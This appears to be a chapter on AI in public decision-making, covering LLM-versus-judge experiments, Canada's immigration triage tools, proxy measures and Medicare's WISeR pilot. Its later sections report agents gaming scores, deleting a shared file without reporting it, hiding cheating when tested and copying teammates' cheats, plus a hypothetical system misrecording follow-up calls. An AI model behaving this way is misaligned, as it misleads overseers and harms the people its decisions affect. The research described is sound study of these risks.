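In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-5 decided eight versions of the case 25 times each and reached the designated answer all 200 times. The judges reached it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either GPT-5's or the judges' decisions.

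| Where the court sits | Law that the doctrine favours | GPT-5 followed it | Judges followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska, full award | 50 of 50 | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, capped award | 50 of 50 | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, full award | 50 of 50 | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, capped award | 50 of 50 | 6 of 23 |

The 52% figure depends heavily on how many judges got the South Dakota version, so it is weak evidence that judges decide at random. Under Wyoming's clear rule, ten of the thirteen judges followed the law. Under South Dakota's standard, 22 of 48 did, and Posner and Saran aren't sure the others were wrong. According to the official commentary, a shared home state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had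 all been there, which looks like an exercise of discretion.

Many of the other departures look like plain mistakes. Of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the two people lived in different states. That was true by then because the driver had moved after the crash, but the standard depends on where they lived when the crash happened. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

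Some judges may also have disliked the cap. Judges followed the doctrine in 23 of 33 cases when it gave the passenger her full award, but in 9 of 28 when it didn't. Two judges in Wyoming openly invoked a public policy exception to get around the rule. The numbers are too small to establish that dislike of the cap affected the rulings. If it did, the overall rate of 52% reflects a mix of confusion, legitimate disagreement and a wish to see an injured woman properly compensated, and an agency that trained a system on such rulings would be training it on all three without labels to distinguish them.

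GPT-5's perfect score also doesn't show whether it weighed the case's connections to each state or turned "likely" into "always", which the rule against fettering discretion forbids. In South Dakota it chose the shared home state 100 times out of 100. Each of those choices is defensible on these facts, but no version of the case made that answer clearly wrong under South Dakota's rule, so either approach could produce a perfect score. GPT-4.1 did something like the second. It chose the shared home state every time, even in Wyoming, where the rule requires the opposite, and so scored 50%.

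Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75% and Llama 4 Scout 50%. GPT-4o, like the judges but unlike GPT-5, was reluctant to apply the cap. In a third of its wrong rulings, it gave Nebraska's lack of a cap as part of the reason.

### Law or justice, but not both

Judges aren't supposed to act on sympathy for a party, so it is an odd thing to test. Many legal decisions involve a more legitimate tension between applying a rule and being fair to the person it affects. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied this tension through six experiments with short written cases and about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

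People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to apply the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

This raises a problem for procedural fidelity that the war crimes appeal does not. The hardship officer has to balance need against gain, and a model that treats its instructions as all-or-nothing will do that badly. The department could specify the balance in the prompt, but it would then be deciding how much gain offsets a given need, just as it would for an optimizer.

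*AI and the Law*, a summary of Katz's research, describes a related result from contract disputes. People sometimes waive their rights or share a loss when the other side falls into real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both morally right and legally correct. This result is relevant to an agency that recovers overpaid benefits if its officers have discretion to waive a debt.

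All of these models are now old, and nothing guarantees that newer ones behave the same way.

### Sentences near the average

Katz and Zamir also found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found the same in sentencing when it compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the researchers suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

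That conclusion depends heavily on the benchmark. Suppose three judges give sentences of 4, 6 and 11 years. Their average is 7, and they miss it by 3, 1 and 4 years, or about 2.7 on average. A model that always gives 9 years misses by only 2, so it beats the judges on this test even though it gives every offender two years more than the judges' average. A consistent system with a moderate bias can easily outscore people who disagree with one another. Whether it should replace them depends on whether their disagreement was noise, which their average doesn't show.

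Models can also be inconsistent. Posner and Saran cite a study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in a set of hypothetical disputes. The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again, some on up to half of the questions, even with the randomness setting at zero.

A model can also share officials' failings. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) is closer to everyday administration than any of the court experiments, because it concerns disability certificates. Experts granted the certificate slightly more often than the language models did. The researchers found no significant link in either group between how well a decision-maker thought the person was functioning and whether that person got the certificate. A small study can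 miss a real link, but if there is none, the models share the experts' failure to base decisions on their own assessments of functioning.

### Tests on newer models

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on real criminal cases from a collection covering 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote three judgments: the one the court gave, one that applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one that relied on grounds with no legal support. The models had to work out the charge, the type of penalty and the sentence from the evidence, the statutes and some comparable precedents. The researchers then checked which of the three judgments each model's outcome was closest to.

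| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

When the four commercial models missed, they still leaned towards rigidity, by 39 cases to 14, but they missed far less often than the earlier experiments might suggest. Part of the reason may be that courts are expected to weigh the circumstances under criminal sentencing law. A model that follows such law closely has to weigh them too, so formalism no longer conflicts with attention to the individual.

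GPT-5.6's 94% score in the table covers only outcomes, so it doesn't show that the model reasons like a court. Being the closest of three is also a loose test, and GPT-5.6 matched the exact sentence in 85% of cases. The researchers changed the participants' names, but the cases were public, so a model's training data may have included some of them. No second group of judges decided the cases from scratch, so nobody knows how many of the 128 another judge would have matched.

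Tu and colleagues also built a system around the weaker Qwen model. One set of AI agents establishes each element of the offence from the evidence, and another agent then applies the law, using notes on what courts have done in comparable circumstances. This raised the number of cases closest to the court from 70 to 109. Removing the notes shifted the errors towards rigidity, while removing the separate fact-finding shifted them towards unsupported grounds. Replacing the audio recordings with written descriptions hurt performance more than removing any other part, which suggests that a typed summary of an interview may lose much of what an officer would have weighed.

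### Whether following the law more closely is a gain

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the law students, and hardly anyone thinks students make better judges. Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

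The argument is too quick, because students could be worse than judges at most of the work and still be right to ignore a war criminal's remorse. In the later *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran themselves leave open whether the trend towards strict rule-following makes models better or worse judges.

Their more serious point comes from legal realism. Judges sometimes bend a rule when it would produce a result most people would find absurd or cruel, and this may help keep the law acceptable to the public. GPT-5 would apply the cap to the injured passenger every time. But an official has less licence to bend rules than a judge. A benefits officer who sets aside a rule out of kindness exceeds the authority the legislature gave, and a model that follows the rule behaves as a lawful officer should.

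That answer works for irrelevant facts. Both of Posner and Saran's experiments varied sympathy in settings where the law gave it little or no role, so they show that a model can ignore what shouldn't count. But much of a hardship officer's work involves sympathetic facts that the statute makes relevant, such as a family sleeping in a car. Whether models give such facts enough weight is a separate question. Katz and Zamir's results on it are discouraging, while Tu and colleagues' are more hopeful.

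Posner's lecture gave a different kind of reason for keeping people involved. When a case could go either way, Posner wants a human to choose, so that everyone else can argue about the choice. The choice between Applicants A and B could go either way, and people can at least ask the officer who makes it to explain.

### A system that learned from officers' files

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), runs systems that learned directly from its officers. It began using the first in 2018 to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), an IRCC briefing note for the minister. In 2022 the department added a model for the rest of the world. Other systems now handle extensions of visitors' stays and applications from spouses and partners.

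IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the process:

1. The tool checks whether an application needs a full review by an officer.
2. It sorts the remaining applications by complexity. Complex ones go to an officer.
3. It approves the eligibility of the routine ones, meaning those that an officer would very probably have approved.
4. An officer carries out the security and criminal checks on every application, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility.

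The tool cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Canada's immigration statute allows automated systems to make decisions, so the limit is the department's own choice.

Officers wrote some of the rules from experience. Machine learning produced others by searching past applications for patterns that show how likely an officer is to approve a similar file. Both kinds are if-then rules that a person can read, and the system can't add rules by itself. Before the department adopts a rule, lawyers check it against Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the statutory criteria, and policy staff check it against government guidance. Migration officers also judge whether it is relevant to the programme, and data analysts test whether it groups applications sensibly.

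The department trusts rules written by officers more than learned rules. According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, every tool with learned rules leaves the final decision to an officer. Two tools can approve an application outright, one for electronic travel authorizations and one for emergency travel from Ukraine, and both use only rules that officers wrote.

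This is a modest and fairly sensible form of imitation learning. The tool copies officers where they nearly always agree and leaves them the files on which they might differ. This avoids the question of whether a decision officers make in 80% of similar cases should be applied to all of them. It also means that an applicant with unusual circumstances still has a person who can listen.

### Bias that passes from the files to the tool

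A tool that only approves can still treat people unfairly, because it affects who gets a quick answer. Suppose that two groups of applicants are equally well qualified, but officers have approved 95% of the first and, out of unfounded suspicion, only 80% of the second. A tool that approves any type of file with a past approval rate above 90% would approve everyone in the first group immediately and leave everyone in the second waiting in the queue. In this invented example, a 15-point gap in approval rates completely divides the groups by how long they wait, though a real tool would use many more facts.

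The tool might also affect refusals, because an officer who sees that a file was not automatically approved may suspect that something is wrong with it. IRCC trains its officers not to draw that conclusion. This training is worth doing, but it is less reliable than not showing officers that information.

Under a government directive, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire used to rate a system's possible effects and set matching safeguards, for tools that make or recommend decisions about applicants. It has completed one for each approval tool that uses learned rules, and it says the rules have been extensively reviewed for bias. It also regularly checks that the tools' results are consistent with those of applications that officers review in full.

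That last check is good at catching a tool that has stopped imitating officers, but it can't catch one that imitates their prejudices, since the biased tool in the example would agree with the biased officers almost perfectly. The legal review of each rule is more likely to catch this bias, and readable rules help because a lawyer can see a condition that mentions nationality. A harmless-looking condition that excludes most people from one country is harder to spot. Finding it requires comparing results for equally qualified people from different groups, and someone other than the original officers has to judge who is equally qualified.

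In 2023 IRCC published a peer review of one tool and an analysis of its effects on different groups, along with the usual impact assessment. But that tool, for working-holiday and similar permits, uses only rules written by officers. Such rules can also contain officers' prejudices, but the reviewers did not have to examine what a model had learned from old files. The department keeps the rules of all its tools secret to prevent fraud, so outsiders can't run the comparison themselves.

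Another tool, which IRCC launched in 2023, looks for patterns in cases where officers confirmed that someone had tried to misuse the system, for example with forged documents. The department uses these patterns to choose applications for further checks. This has the same selective labels problem as bail. If officers used to verify documents from some countries more often, they will have confirmed more fraud there, even if fraud was no more common there, and the tool may direct more checks to those countries. IRCC doesn't show the tool's output to the officers who decide applications. That reduces the risk of a refusal based on a flag alone, but it doesn't change who gets checked. Random checks on a small share of all applications would help, as they would for water pollution.

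Canadian courts review the decisions that officers make after this sorting. Tao (2025), an immigration lawyer, argues in the thesis *Fair Process* that they have struggled to do so because a poor understanding of how automation has changed the process weakens their review of both procedural fairness and the reasonableness of the result. Tao would put procedural protections into the immigration statute, so that the department has to get the process right before anyone goes to court. Inherited bias is a good reason for such protections, because an officer can write sound reasons for refusing one applicant, and a judge who reads only that file will not learn that a rule derived from old decisions spared thousands of similar applicants the same scrutiny.

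## What happens when the measured outcome leaves something out

A system trained on outcomes copies less of officers' prejudice than one trained on their decisions. But it depends on a measure of success, and a bad measure can lead it to make choices that few officers would make.

Suppose a third applicant, C, asks for the hardship grant. C has a steady job and a patient landlord and will probably be fine without help.

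| | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stable housing without the grant | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| The same chance with the grant | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Gain from the grant | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

If the department scores its system on the share of grant recipients in stable housing, the system funds C. After 100 such rounds, the department could report that 90% of recipients had a stable home, although only five of them would have lacked one without the grant. Funding B each time would house 35 more people, but the department would report a success rate of 75%.

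A little algebra shows how perverse the score is. Need, as before, is one minus the chance of stable housing without the grant, so

$$\text{chance with the grant} = (1 - \text{need}) + \text{gain} = 1 + \text{gain} - \text{need}.$$

The 1 is the same for everybody, so it can't affect the ranking. That leaves the earlier formula, gain plus $r$ times need, with $r$ set to $-1$, which counts severity of need against applicants at full weight. "90% of our recipients have a stable home" would look respectable in an annual report, but nobody at a public meeting would propose counting need against applicants this way.

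### Three different faults

The share of recipients in stable housing is the wrong measure because it can rise while the grants do less good. Measuring how much the grants increase stable housing corrects this, and the system then funds B.

Gain is a sound measure, but of only one thing the statute cares about. More accurate housing data won't add severity of need to the score. (This is the omitted payoff bias that complicated the New York bail comparison.)

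The system can also influence some measures. Suppose it makes the six-month follow-up calls, and 70 of 100 recipients have stable housing. If it records 20 of the other 30 as impossible to reach, the reported rate rises from 70% to 87.5% (70 of 80), although nobody's housing has changed. MONA, the training method that rewards each step separately, is meant to remove the incentive for such plans when they take several steps, but it wouldn't stop a system from funding C if the final score still favoured C.

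A model that only ranks applicants can't distort the calls because it takes no part in them. This fault therefore matters more as departments move from scoring models to agents that handle cases.

### Cost in place of need

A well-known example of a wrong measure comes from American health care. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for programmes that gave extra attention to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined its scores at a large hospital. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more.

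The algorithm predicted cost quite well for both Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

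The developer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the disparity by 84%. The problem had been the choice of target rather than the optimization. But the new version still ranked patients by how ill they would be, not by how much the programme would help them.

### Paying contractors for refusals

In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, doctors now need advance approval for more than a dozen services, such as epidural steroid injections, to be sure that Medicare will pay. Private technology companies assess the requests and may use AI to do so.

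CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out how the agency that runs Medicare pays them:

1. A company refuses a request because it doesn't meet Medicare's coverage criteria.
2. CMS looks up what Medicare spends on average for that service in that region.
3. It applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and timeliness.
4. It pays the company the result, unless the refusal is later overturned.

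CMS intends to reduce wasteful care without changing what Medicare covers. The payment is based on refusals that stand, but a refusal can stand because it was right or because the patient and doctor gave up.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%. Suppose a company makes 1,000 correct refusals at $100 each, earning $100,000. It then adds 300 wrong refusals. Doctors get 100 of these overturned, and the company's poor accuracy reduces its payments by the full 10%. It now earns $90 for each of the remaining 1,200 refusals, or $108,000, before the cost of handling any resubmissions.

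CMS has other safeguards. A clinician must review every refusal, doctors can resubmit without limit at the company's expense, and CMS can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. These safeguards make careless refusals riskier than they look from the arithmetic alone, but they rely on audits or on someone contesting the refusal.

The early record is poor, though it doesn't prove the payments are to blame. According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent warnings to four of the six companies. It warned Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". The other warnings were largely about backlogs, unsent letters and an online portal that didn't open on time. Those problems look like the result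 of a rushed launch. One company told CMS it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, which is the opposite of what the payment rewards.

The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) describes a *Washington Post* analysis of requests in Texas. It found that 62% were approved at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in the private plans that many Medicare patients choose. The gap with private plans is weak evidence, since CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste. The reversals are stronger evidence because, if the figures are right, people approved more than half of the requests that the initial process had not.

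The payment formula barely accounts for the harm that delays cause. The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office describes a retired mailman with scoliosis whose injection WISeR refused on March 4, 2026. His provider appealed, and approval came on March 30, more than seven weeks after the application. Until then he was in too much pain to leave the house. The company loses its fee for a refusal like this one, but it would have kept it if his provider had not appealed.

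WISeR may be weak evidence about AI as such. An anonymous engineer told Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* that the software differs little from what insurers have used for decades, and that CMS staff make the final decisions. On the second point, Hanson quotes a contrary finding by the Government Accountability Office that CMS "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The letters also don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. The safest conclusion is that the incentive would tempt a company whether people or models did its reviewing, though a model trained to maximize the company's fees would be less constrained by ethical concerns than a nurse.

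### Finding refugees a place to work

Optimizing an incomplete measure doesn't always do harm. Governments and charities that resettle refugees have often chosen where each family will live based on which places had room. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) used records from the United States and Switzerland to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each possible location. Their algorithm then chose the placements with the highest predicted employment overall, within each location's capacity.

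Maximizing the expected number of families in work can mean not sending a family where it would do best. Suppose a city and a town have room for one family each. The first family's chance of finding work is 0.50 in the city and 0.40 in the town, and the second family's is 0.30 in the city and 0.10 in the town. Sending the first family to the city and the second to the town produces an expected 0.60 families in work. Swapping them produces 0.70, because the city raises the second family's chance by 0.20 and the first family's by only 0.10.

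The algorithm raised predicted employment among past arrivals from about 34% to 48% in the United States and from 15% to 26% in Switzerland. HIAS, an American resettlement agency, began using similar software called Annie in 2018. Ahani, Andersson and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* that Annie could raise early employment by 22 to 38%.

These estimates all come from old records and assume that a place that suited a few Eritrean mechanics will suit more of them. Only a field trial can test that properly, and Switzerland announced one in 2018. Still, the estimated gains are large enough that much of the benefit would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

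Measuring employment leaves out a lot, such as friends, schools and whether a family feels safe. This does less damage here than measuring housing rates did in the grant example. Every family gets a place, so a low score doesn't exclude anyone. The old method often ignored employment and most of those other things too, so the algorithm had little to displace. The algorithm also can't raise its score by choosing people who would have found work anyway, because the list of arrivals is fixed. Staff who use Annie can change its suggestions, for example to place a sick child near a hospital.

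The measure still gives the algorithm no basis for placing some people. A grandmother who will never look for work, for example, adds nothing to the score wherever she lives. A resettlement agency can place such people by hand, or set rules that the algorithm must satisfy before it considers employment.

### How often capable systems exploit a score

An AI agent that writes code, sends messages and edits files has many more ways to raise its score than refugee placement software, which picks from a list of towns. Researchers now measure how often agents use these additional ways.

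Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, had seven agents build prediction models from data in which the researchers had planted an optional shortcut. In one task, records from the same person or device appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could learn a pattern that would also work for new people, or look up each person's earlier results. The lookup scored better on the public test but failed on a hidden test with new people. A benefits model that relied on recognising returning applicants would likewise test well on them but fail on first-time applicants.

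The agents took shortcuts in 57.1% of runs. A warning not to use them reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In most of the runs where they cheated, six of the seven agents had written something showing they recognised the problem, so better understanding alone wouldn't have stopped them.

Newer models vary widely in how often they game their scoring. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The amount of free space correctly measured part of what the user wanted, much as gain does for the grant.

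A model's cheating rate can vary widely between tests, so 0.8% should not be read as a fixed property of a model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, warns against pooling reward-hacking rates because they depend on the task and the opportunity. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in one set of experiments, described below, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that it cheated in about 30% of runs on a different benchmark. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on that benchmark. peralice describes this work as very tentative. Some models also conceal their cheating or cheat less when told that they are being tested, so low rates may understate how often models cheat.

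Greater capability doesn't reliably reduce or worsen the problem. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that every model in one set of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. The training method may matter more. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a version with further reinforcement learning. That is only one comparison within one family of models, but the increase is what one would expect.

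*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical argument that training on results favours a shortcut over real reasoning when the shortcut predicts the reward just as well and is easier to learn. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the shortcut works there too. The argument assumes that such a shortcut exists, so a department would still need to find out whether there is one in its own case.

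Cheating can make a system's performance impossible to judge. METR, an independent evaluator, tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. With a range that wide, an agency would struggle to show a court that its system worked.

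### Cheating that spreads

A department will probably run more than one agent, perhaps hundreds that read one another's case notes, and agents can behave differently together than they do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the tests and invited the agent to stop and report any problem it couldn't solve as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking that rule.

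When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Most of the increase came from a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members that saw the empty record but not the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

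Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After one warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat that was already marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

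The results have limits. Fourteen of the experiments used only one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems in which honest work couldn't pass. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Offices do contain faulty tests, however. Suppose a benefits system won't close a case until a field for "previous address" is filled in, and an applicant has been sleeping in a car. One agent enters the address of the nearest hostel, and the system accepts the file. If other agents can read that file, Vaid's results suggest that the department should worry about them entering false addresses too. Checking the entry before the system accepts the file would be safer than correcting it afterwards.

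### Limiting an optimizer nobody can vouch for

A department may have to decide whether to use an optimizer without knowing its true objective. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask in *Friend or Foe* how to limit the damage in that case. In their model, a designer can fix the share of each group that the AI may treat and restrict what the AI can learn about people within the group.

Suppose the treatment is a grant. Giving it scores +1 if the person is housed because of it and −1 if it doesn't help them, and refusing it scores 0. If officials know that the grant would help 40% of a group, but not which 40%, funding everyone would score an average of −0.2 per person, which is worse than funding nobody.

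If the AI has perfect information and good aims, it funds the right 40% and scores 0.40 per person in the group. If its aims are the reverse of the department's, it uses the same information to fund only people the grant won't help, and scores −0.40.

Now suppose the department allows only information that never puts anyone's chance of benefiting below 0.2. At best, this information identifies a quarter of the group as certain to benefit and leaves everyone else at 0.2, which keeps the average at $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. The department sets the funding rate at 25%. A good AI scores 0.25. A bad one funds people with a 0.2 chance, who are worth $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ each, and scores $-0.15$.

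| What the AI can learn about applicants | Share funded | Best case | Worst case | Possible loss per unit of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40% | 0.40 | −0.40 | 1.00 |
| Who will surely benefit, but not who surely won't | 25% | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| Who surely won't benefit, but not who surely will | 50% | 0.30 | −0.50 | 1.67 |

The last row limits the chance of benefiting to at most 0.8 and allows it to fall to zero. This is the worst option, because a hostile system can use it to identify exactly whom to fund. Fudenberg and Liang prove more generally that when a treatment is unlikely to help, the designer should never limit evidence that it will help someone, but may limit evidence that it won't. When the treatment is likely to help, the reverse holds.

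They also show that a cautious designer should rely on the AI only in groups where the treatment helps close to half of the people. In this example, if the grant helps a share $p$ of the group and $p$ is below one half, the possible loss per unit of possible gain is at least $1 - 2p$, however the department restricts the information. This minimum is 0.2 when the grant helps 40% of the group and 0.8 when it helps 10%. In the second group, refusing everyone is already right nine times in ten, so the AI can add little.

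Public law complicates both controls. In *Peko-Wallsend*, the court ruled against a minister who had not seen a material fact. A department that deliberately hid such facts from its system would find its decision harder to defend in court, unless an officer considered them instead. A fixed approval rate suits a grant with a fixed budget, but not Medicare, which should cover everyone who meets its criteria, however many qualify.

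Rates also don't show who receives the grants, since funding C uses one grant just as funding B does. To account for the difference, the department could define its groups by need and reserve most grants for people at serious risk of losing their homes. C would then compete with other nearly secure people for a small share of the money.

### When imperfect alignment is good enough

Fudenberg and Liang's designer plans for an AI that might be an enemy. Most delegates are only somewhat unreliable, and people use them anyway. For example, people hire financial advisers who charge more than they would like, because the advisers know more. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when delegating to a somewhat unreliable AI is worthwhile, given how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating,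 and its reach (the actions available to it).

Handing over every possible decision requires a great deal. Even if the AI shares the person's values, the person must trust its expectations completely:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{AI}(X) \ge t] \ge t.$$

Here $X$ is any quantity that matters, and $\pi$ stands for the person's own beliefs. If the person learns that the AI's expected value for $X$ is at least $t$, their own expected value must also be at least $t$, for every $X$ and $t$. If the AI's values might differ from the person's, the person must also agree with its preferences between actions once they know its beliefs and values. Hardly any system or official meets that standard.

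Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. The person should delegate if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI's cases}}[u(\text{AI's choice})] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{own cases}}[u(\text{own choice})],$$

where $u$ is the person's own scale of value, not the AI's. Suppose that, by the department's own lights, an optimizer does 4 points better than an officer on an ordinary application and 30 points worse on one with a danger that the form doesn't record. If $s$ is the share of dangerous cases, delegation is worthwhile when $4(1-s) > 30s$, which means when $s$ is below about 12%. Sending the dangerous cases to an officer would be better still, if anyone could pick them out.

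The two sides of the inequality cover different cases because an AI with greater reach encounters different situations. A system that can negotiate with landlords may find homes no officer would have found, but it may also press a landlord to keep someone as a tenant on paper until the six-month call. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that a somewhat misaligned AI with greater reach may be worth using, and that a trustworthy one may not be worth using if its reach leads it into worse situations.

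The rule is useful for organising an argument but hard to apply, because the department has to assign probabilities to the system's possible objectives and to the cases that will come up. After the reward-hacking results, reasonable people could give very different probabilities for the same model. Fudenberg and Liang avoid assigning a probability to misalignment by considering only the best and worst cases, but this means planning for an adversarial system.

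Neither approach determines what a department should value. If $u$ counts only housing, a system that does not use severity of need will still pass the calculation.

### Officials chase targets too

Supporters of optimization can reply that these problems did not begin with AI. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that American job-training agencies timed their reports of trainees finishing to improve their measured results. If the anonymous engineer is right about WISeR, people are largely responsible for the refusals there too. A department that pays its officers by the share of recipients in stable housing should expect them to treat applicant C as an optimizing AI would.

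The comparison is fair, but some officers would fund A anyway and accept a poor rating. An optimizer that ranks by the score would pass over A in every office on the same day.

The other half of the reply is that people can correct a bad measure once they see it. For example, when the developer of the health-care algorithm changed its target, most of the disparity disappeared. No one has achieved as much by asking thousands of doctors to be less biased. With the hardship grant, asking how many recipients would have had a home anyway would expose the mistake.

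Someone has to ask whether the measured outcome leaves something out. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare cost with illness because a hospital gave them both sets of records, and EFF had to sue to learn how little money a WISeR company loses for a poor quality score. A missing purpose is harder to see than a wrong measure, because even complete housing figures won't show that severity of need also matters under the statute. A lawyer, an applicant or a legislator has to point that out.

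Problems are hardest to correct when the system influences its own measure, because it distorts the figures that would reveal them. If it records unhoused recipients as impossible to reach, the department sees a success rate of 87.5% and has no reason to look further. The simplest protection is to have someone other than the system make the calls.

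## Whether a person can contest each kind of decision

An applicant who has lost a grant often knows something the system missed, such as an illness that the form had no question about. That knowledge can correct the decision only if the applicant can contest it. Contesting it requires notice of the decision, the grounds for it, access to the evidence, a reviewer who can judge those grounds, and a remedy that comes soon enough to help.

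Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* compares how different countries would treat an invented restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, whose story follows a real Dutch case. She applies on a government platform for a bonus to cover losses during the COVID pandemic, and reads on the last page that she doesn't qualify. The platform won't let her change the application or submit another. She learns that the page was a formal refusal only when she asks the office. Nobody hears her side or gives her a reason, so she can't tell whether she lost the money over a typing mistake.

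The platform seems to apply fixed, written rules, so the office could have explained the refusal in a sentence. An agency that uses a trained model may be unable to explain a refusal even when it wants to.

### When an official must give reasons

English law places no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. As Sales explains, statutes require reasons for some decisions, and courts usually imply a duty when a decision resembles a court's or when fairness demands it. In *Doody* (1993), the Home Secretary had set the minimum time that prisoners serving mandatory life sentences must spend in prison, without explaining the figures. The House of Lords held that he must show "how his mind is working". A prisoner who doesn't know the reasons can't tell whether they contain an error that a court could correct.

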